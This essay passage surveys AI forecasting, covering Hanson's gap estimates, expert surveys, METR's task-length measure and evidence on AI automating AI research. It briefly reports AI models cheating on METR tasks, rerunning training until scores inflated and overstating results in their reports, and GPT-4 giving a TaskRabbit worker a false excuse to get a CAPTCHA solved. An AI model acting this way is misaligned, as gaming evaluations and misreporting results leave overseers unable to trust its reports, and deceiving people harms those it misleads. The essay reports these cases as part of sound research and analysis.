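Robin Hanson's estimate is the plainest example of turning the size of the gap into a date. Hanson, who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, went back to a conference on probability in AI in 2012 and tried to judge how far the field had come. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its 2,247 descriptions as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem, but that the field still had a long way to go. He guessed from this that it had closed 5 to 10% of the gap in twenty years, and veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

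Dividing twenty years by those shares gives 200 to 400 years in total, with 180 to 380 left. Hanson concluded that, if progress continued at the same rate, there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". Over the next five years he asked more researchers about their own subfields.

| Subfield | Researcher and year | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that speed |
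|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

He asked about each subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can pick out the areas that progressed most. He also had reasons not to expect a sudden jump. According to AI Impacts' notes on his views, the current boom looked to him like earlier ones. He thought that if progress comes in small steps and nobody knows how many remain, there is no good reason to think only five years' worth are left.

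His table has held up better as a ranking than as a set of dates. Language was near the top, and robots still have trouble using their hands. Cardie's answer implies human-level language processing in 2093, but GPT-4 matched people on a test of everyday common sense in text in 2023. Mitchell's implies 2392 for analogies, but by 2026 models were beating the human testers at the ARC grid puzzles, which are a kind of visual analogy. These tests cover only part of each subfield, but the untested part would have to be enormous to take another three and a half centuries.

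One objection concerns computing power. The amount available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years that Hanson's colleagues were describing. If the 372-year wait that AI Impacts derived from his survey resembles the twenty years before it, computing power will grow by

1,000^(372 ÷ 20) ≈ 10⁵⁶

That is more computation than ordinary hardware could do if powered by all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth, and far more than evolution needed to produce people. It seems more likely that the researchers' percentages would have risen faster as computers improved. Hanson could reply that a lack of computing was not what held AI back, so more computing would not help, but the networks of 2012 and later are evidence against that.

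Answers also varied with how long respondents had worked in AI. In AI Impacts' larger 2016 survey, the answers of people with under ten years in their subfield implied a wait of 24 years from 2020. The answers of those with at least ten years implied 86 years, and those of the eight people with at least twenty implied 142. If progress had recently sped up, the veterans' estimates would have been too long because they averaged in many slow years. The newcomers may instead have been too impressed by recent progress, although events so far have fit their shorter estimates better.

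### Ng, Etzioni and Brooks

Andrew Ng, who had led the cat experiment, used the size of the gap to argue about which problems deserved attention. In 2015 he said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle and overcrowd Mars, but nobody had set foot there yet.

Ng claimed both that the problem is far away and that nobody can usefully work on it until it is closer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI research was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's analogy is an argument against waiting to prepare, and it leaves open how far away the problem is.

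Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, took a poll. In 2016 he asked the fellows of the main American AI society when people would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied:

- none chose the next 10 years;
- 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years;
- 67.5% chose more than 25 years;
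- 25% chose never.

In an article called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni added the last two groups together and reported that 92.5% put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that he had not asked about threats. Somebody who expects superintelligence in thirty years may already be worried about it. The ten-year period ended in September 2026 without a system that fits Bostrom's definition, as the fellows had predicted. Nobody can score the "more than 25 years" answers before 2041.

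Rodney Brooks, who in 2014 had expected a wait of centuries, argued in a 2017 essay that other people's dates were too early because they mistook performance for competence. A person who labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park" can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one and whether it is edible. When a program produces the same label, observers assume it can answer such questions too, but programs in 2017 could not.

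The warning was sound, and forecasters who ignore it will overestimate how much of the gap AI has closed. But Brooks's distinction describes AI's abilities at one moment, and forecasters couldn't use it to predict how soon they would improve. Current models that can label the photograph can also answer the questions about Frisbees.

### Go, birds and mathematics

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. He had good reason to think so, because a chess player chooses among about 35 moves at each turn and a Go player among about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering 1.5 million sequences in chess and almost 4 billion in Go, and the gap widens with every further move.

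In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone head start, guessed that a program would need another ten years to beat a top professional without one. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Hut was right that chess-style search would not work, but his forecast of a hundred years assumed that programs would keep using it, and DeepMind used a different method.

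In September 2014 the cartoonist Randall Munroe published an *xkcd* strip in which a programmer says she needs a few hours to build a feature that checks whether a user took a photo in a national park, but a research team and five years for one that checks whether the photo shows a bird. The photo site Flickr put a working version online the next month. The programmer's estimate was fair for someone starting from nothing, but research teams had already done the work, and AlexNet was two years old.

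Single forecasts like these are easy to cherry-pick for comic value. A fairer test is the 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would manage each of 32 tasks.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Not by the end of 2025 |
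| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts in 2023 and found that the researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. That is a respectable result, but the check could count only tasks that were due by then or that AI had already done, so it could not include the 25-year error on the Putnam. The researchers did well on tasks they thought were close and badly on at least one they thought was a generation away.

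Short-term forecasts about mathematics were also wrong. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned experienced forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

### Driving and radiology

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of 2,849 miles. They worked the pedals and steered for the other 52 miles. If the gap were measured in miles, the steering problem would have seemed nearly solved.

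Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. In October 2020, 25 years after the minivan's trip, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in some suburbs of Phoenix.

Much of the delay came from rare events. One of Google's test cars met a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the road. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event and each happens once in 10 million miles. A car would meet one about every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for an ordinary driver. But recording ten examples of any particular kind would take about 100 million miles of driving.

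The required reliability is also far higher than the minivan's 98.2% suggests. American drivers have a crash that the police record about once every 500,000 miles. A car that needs rescuing every 1,000 miles looks almost finished to a passenger, but its makers still have to halve the error rate nine times. Proving that they have done it takes even longer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

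−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years.

Small error rates are equally damaging in office work with many steps. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of a system that gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the system's chance of finishing twenty steps correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

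| Success at each step | 20 steps | 200 steps | Steps it can take with a 50% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.004% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 693 |

From the first row to the last, the score on a single step rises by less than five points, but the length of job the system can finish grows fiftyfold. A test that scores only single steps would make the gap look nearly closed throughout. By the same arithmetic, an agent that notices and repairs half its errors can finish jobs twice as long.

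The best-known forecast about radiology came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

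Networks matched radiologists on particular findings within a few years of Hinton's remark. But a pneumonia network that John Zech and colleagues tested in 2018 did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data, and it had learned to tell which hospital an image came from. Networks also have few examples of rare diseases to learn from. Mousa also cites a study in which reading images took only 36% of radiologists' time, so Hinton had forecast the end of a job from how close machines were to doing one of its tasks.

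Whether a gap looks small depends on how the forecaster measures it. Average scores made machines look close to matching human drivers when the errors that remained were the serious ones. Machines caught up quickly in image labelling and Go partly because an occasional mistake in those tasks does no harm.

### How far apart are an average person and a genius?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since about 2000, argued in 2008 that people judge intelligence on a misleading scale. They place a village idiot and Einstein near opposite ends, but the two are almost at the same point on a scale that starts with mice and chimpanzees and continues beyond humans.

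He argues from genetics. A complicated organ depends on many genes working together, and every child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes. If the essential genes varied from person to person, most children would inherit an incomplete set that didn't work. Nearly everyone must therefore have the same basic brain, and Einstein's differed only in small adjustments. A machine might take decades to pass the mouse and the chimpanzee and then go from idiot to Einstein very quickly, so the remaining gap would look wide until shortly before it closed.

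The blogger Scott Alexander set this against the record in 2017, in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*. Chess programs did not rush through the human range. In 1967 a program from MIT played in tournaments at about the level of an ordinary club member, with a rating near 1,500. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800, thirty years later. Chess ratings translate directly into results:

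expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(difference ÷ 400))

At a rating difference of 1,300, the club player can expect one point in about 1,800 games. The best programs are now rated around 3,600, so Kasparov at his 1997 strength could expect about one point in 100 games against them. Computer ratings are only loosely comparable with human ones, but the club player seems to have been further below Kasparov than Kasparov was below today's best programs.

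Alexander suggested several reasons why people might differ so much despite a common design. Everyone carries harmful mutations, and a brain with many of them may resemble a machine with broken parts. People also did not evolve to play chess, so their skill at it may depend on how well brain circuits that evolved for other purposes happen to suit the game.

Mathematics looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. On the MATH test, a doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best model passed the student's score in 2022 and the medallist's in 2024. In Go, AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and, after 36 hours of training, surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Human designers had taken decades to bring Go programs through the same range.

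So the human range is wide in chess, and Yudkowsky was wrong to expect machines to cross it quickly there. The length of a crossing depends mostly on how fast the method is improving at the time. His practical warning still partly holds, because someone who saw a model score below the doctoral student in 2021 had about three years before models overtook the medallist.

### Asking experts for a date

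Surveys avoid the division by asking researchers directly for a year, but the results depend on the wording. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks in every occupation. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, so at least one of the dates must be wrong by decades.

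The forecast dates also change from survey to survey. Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 gave 2040 to 2050 as the date for even odds. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 changed their date from 2062 to 2076. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, the date for machines being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

A newer panel surveys some of the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first three rounds, in which experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The panel includes superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree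 that a commercial AI system outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

Those dates are 21 and 24 years away, a common distance in AI forecasts and a reason for caution. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected the 95 predictions that Brooks cited in 2014 and found that 15 to 25 years ahead was the most common answer. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from earlier predictions that had failed.

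Their finding that experts did no better than non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data did not separate experts from non-experts. A column headed "expert authority" recorded how each person had reached the prediction, but somebody had read it as a list of experts. Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Both authors agreed this was an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by occupation.

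| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a good deal, although some contain very few people. The table does not show who was right. AI Impacts names only two plausible large biases towards early dates: researchers who believe general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The clustering at 15 to 25 years roughly remains after the correction for every group except "everyone else".

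### METR's measure of task length

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has replaced "share of the distance" with a unit that people can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects software tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. The current set has 228, from looking up a fact to work that takes longer than a day.
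2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR lacks usable timings and relies on an expert's judgement.
3. An AI agent tries each task about six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t: log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t
5. The *time horizon* is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

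The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of 17.4 hours. The horizon doubled eight times in about 37 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196.5 days, and Metavert gives 129 days for the period since 2023.

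At 80% success the Mythos horizon falls from 17.4 hours to 3.1. Those two points fix the curve, and extending it to higher reliability gives a rough idea of what the model could do unsupervised:

| Required success rate | Longest task for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | About 27 minutes |
| 99% | Three or four minutes |

*Misplaced panic over AI progress* says that work can go straight to customers only if the success rate is at least 95 to 99.9%, depending on the field. By that standard, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of two days' work can be trusted with tasks of half an hour at most. The bottom two rows are extrapolations, and METR considers a 99% success rate too hard to measure with its current tasks.

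If every step of a task carried the same risk, the 80% horizon would be a third of the 50% horizon. For Mythos it is less than a fifth, so tasks of the same length must differ in how hard they are for AI. On tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

Statisticians have questioned the individual horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human timings could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who do not dispute the exponential growth, found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes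 to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold improvements.

The test has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks, and METR endorses none of the three resulting estimates of its horizon: 11 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, 71 if they are left out and more than 270 if they count as successes.

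In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models' ability on checkable tasks was still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

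This supports the main criticism of the measure, that its tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

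A forty-fold error amounts to a little over five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by less than two years if horizons double every 129 days. Naam's criticism implies a long wait only if horizons in real work are also growing more slowly than METR's. Naam argues that they are, and that OpenAI's internal horizon fell further behind the extrapolation between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, but evidence of slower growth would matter most for a forecast.

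Recent forecasts of METR's measure have been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

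Forecasts of AI that can replace a worker have also been premature. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speculated in 2023 that human-level AI "could happen in two or three years". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

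Hanson's assumption of constant speed now looks doubtful inside at least one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

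## 2014 to 2026: whether AI must close the gap before it dominates

Hanson's work, the surveys and METR's studies were all attempts to measure how far AI is from doing what people do. But AI could become dominant before it matches people at everything, unless dominance requires every human skill. Katja Grace raised a related question in September 2014, in an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

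The book *Superintelligence* quotes Knuth's remark that AI had mastered thinking but not what people do without thinking. Grace (2014) noted in *Superintelligence Reading Group* that researchers had hardly tried to automate some kinds of thinking, such as theorising about the world, winning political struggles and starting successful companies. These presumably also need skills that people find effortless. If machines acquired vision and common sense, would the rest of what these kinds of thinking require be easy to automate, like chess in a new domain, or as hard as vision had been?

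Participants disagreed. One guessed that the thinking involved in research needs very little computation compared with what the brain uses for perception. The obstacle was working out which computation to do, and nobody knew how to automate that. Sebastian Hagen pointed out that people still did mathematics and programming, which need neither eyes nor hands, even though a machine that could program would have been worth a lot of money. Hagen concluded that the thinking itself was hard to automate. Someone else called writing and debugging code the easy part of programming, and said that deciding what the program has to do would take something close to human ability.

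Hagen's two examples have changed a great deal since then. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that AI increasingly also writes the tests and checks the code. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved under 10% of the hardest tier in early 2026, and that Fable 5 solved 88% later that year.

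The optimists in the reading group were roughly right about thinking that a computer can check. Models matched people on a test of everyday common sense in 2023 and in much of mathematics and programming within three years, and this progress did not depend on better robot hands. There is less evidence on Grace's other examples. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of their organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models averaged 65%, but nobody has a comparable test for winning a political struggle.

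Another participant in 2014 doubted that human-level ability was the right thing to watch for, arguing that a system "quite deficient in some ways" might still be extremely dangerous. In this participant's view, a single genius with few resources is not dangerous, because people become dangerous when they form groups, draw on existing knowledge and coordinate. Someone else disputed the point about the lone genius but agreed that an AI could be a concern without the full range of human abilities.

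Grace asked which characteristics would make a system dangerous. One answer, drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, was a *self-amplifying* ability, which a system can use to increase that same ability. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate.

### AI that does AI research

The argument for a short wait starts from that skill:

1. Much of AI research consists of improving software and of designing and running experiments.
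2. AI is becoming good at this work.
3. Better AI does the research faster, which produces still better AI.
4. The faster research can then be aimed at whatever AI still does badly, including handling objects.

If all four steps hold, AI could be far worse than people at folding laundry one year and better soon afterwards. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that accepting the first two steps requires believing that much of AI research is essentially software engineering. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) is sceptical.

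AI companies say that parts of this have begun. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model carrying out a late stage of another's training from a rather vague instruction. It also quotes Anthropic, which said in June 2026 that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

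The third step is less certain than it looks, because AI may speed up only part of the work. If a share f of a project becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast, and the other 20% of the work takes 71% of the time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. OpenAI names tasks that are hard to automate and a shortage of computing as possible limits, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Much of the further speedup therefore depends on how good AI is at the parts of research that people still do, such as choosing experiments and having new ideas.

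In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight new research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions and could not use AI to design their experiments. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

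Their main measure compares the chip time that the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. This estimate is highly uncertain because it rests on only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

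The models' final results improved much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored speed and compared only the final scores, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Doubling every three months multiplies a quantity by 16 in a year, while doubling every 14.6 months multiplies it by about 1.8. Models have therefore become much faster at reaching a good solution, but their ability to find an excellent one has improved less. When they put the faster rate into a published model of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

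Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. It found no major components that were new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. The experts mostly combined published parts, and modified a published part in 8% of cases. So this test is weak evidence that models lack an originality that people have.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training.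 Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models' reports overstated their results. The models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and the transcripts include their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not fully match it, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

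The comparison is harsh because SDPO worked, and many ideas that researchers try do not. Most human teams with the same 3,000 hours would presumably also fall short of SDPO. Owen and Bye had no such teams for comparison, and they have tested only one invention so far.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the score. They found two research papers that were finished but not yet public, and gave an AI agent the question behind each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when a table of data has changed too much for a model to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI usage and more money for graphics chips. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale of 1 to 6.

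The human graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Nine out of eleven colleagues surveyed in advance had not expected this. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

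Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. But in a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways with different agent software, so a quirk of the original set-up is unlikely to explain the failures.

Opus 4.8 also took Jaffe and Sherburn's test, where its multiplier of 0.84 was close to that of the best human experts. It could choose experiments almost as well as an expert when it had a score to improve, but without one it could not tell a publishable result from a poor one. How much this slows AI progress depends on how much of the research it needs is open-ended rather than aimed at raising a known score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

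Companies have better evidence on that, but they publish little of it. Google DeepMind's statements are hard to reconcile. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reports that the lab saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing and organisational investment. But The News International (November 2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains. According to Radar Digital's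 *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models.

Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the lab may need increasing help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind, or a looser definition of self-improvement. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed also rests on evidence that outsiders cannot see. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, want more experiments for the same reason.

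A short wait is possible even if AI contributes little to the research. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that the human brain proves a good enough learning algorithm exists, and that evolution cannot have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find it. He put the total that AI developers had used by March 2025 at 10³⁰ at most, and expected it to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. If every tenfold increase between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to produce the algorithm, the chance of finding it by then is:

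3 ÷ (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halved the 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030 to 10%, to allow for mistakes in the model. He thought the true chance was higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. In this model, research that used computing power ten times as efficiently would add one more tenfold step and raise the 20% to about 27%. The argument for a fast takeoff depends on a much larger effect. But the model treats invention as a nearly blind search, and a researcher who learns from each experiment should do better.

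### Hands, missing checks and old factories

People who expect a long wait before AI becomes dominant point first to physical work. Robots still do housework poorly, and AI depends on power stations and chip factories that software cannot build by itself, however clever it is.

A common reply is that AI can hire people who have the skills it lacks. A company director does not need to know how to wire a building, only how to find and pay an electrician. In a test that OpenAI reported in March 2023, messages from GPT-4 persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep automated programs out. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 produced a false excuse about poor eyesight. Researchers handled some of the steps, but the worker supplied the missing skill without knowing that the customer was an AI.

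Hiring works less well for the economy as a whole, because there are only so many people to hire. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. If AI took over all of those jobs and everyone who had held them moved into the rest, the workforce in the remaining jobs would grow from 63% to 100% of all workers, an increase of 59%. This large increase could happen only once, and further growth would need either better robots or more output per worker. People can therefore make up for AI's lack of dexterity when it needs a particular thing done, but not if AI is supposed to make the economy many times larger.

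The argument about checks comes from Arvind Narayanan, who in AI as Normal Technology calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth. He suspects that the two limits he raised against Moravec's paradox, missing checks and missing knowledge, will hold AI back in fields such as law and medicine. But he says the same limits apply to people, which weakens the argument as a case against AI dominance. People run companies and governments with late, noisy and ambiguous feedback, and AI would only need better judgement than theirs to overtake them.

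Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much worse models do when they cannot check their work, using versions of four tasks that hid the score and how graders calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, halving it sets a model back about three months. However, four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and a hidden score is easier to guess than the merits of a peace treaty. Owen and Bye's result also suggests that missing checks are only part of the problem, because their agents could measure how well a method worked and still did not invent a good one.

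Narayanan also argues that useful technologies spread slowly even after they work. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, a delay the economic historian Paul David explained in 1990. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who merely replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big savings came when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and house them in a light single-storey building. Most factories had been built for shafts and belts, and their owners did not want to tear them down early.

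The AI equivalent of a new building might be a hospital or insurer that has reorganised its work, legal responsibilities and staff around what machines do well. Narayanan concludes that society has plenty of time to react after a new ability appears, but often wastes that time.

This argument is strong for most of the economy but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it is ready, on computers they already own and without any customer's permission. If AI research speeds up first, AI could become much more capable while hospitals are still deciding how to use the previous year's version. Competition could also shorten the delay elsewhere, since a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, just as a new factory could be designed for electric motors.

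### What people mean by dominance

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from people predicting different events. Grace warned in 2014 that even "human-level" was ambiguous, since it could mean doing a job as well as a person at any price, or at a person's price. AI might replace nearly everyone by doing slightly worse work cheaply. If a machine had to match people at every skill to count as human-level, it would be far better than people at many of them by the time it qualified, so some effects of human-level AI could arrive before then.

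Dominance has at least three meanings in this debate, and different gaps matter for each:

| AI is dominant when it… | Gaps that matter most | Gaps that matter less |
|---|---|---|
| produces most economic output | Handling objects, reliability, cost, adoption | Originality |
| makes most important decisions | Judgement without quick feedback, people's trust | Handling objects |
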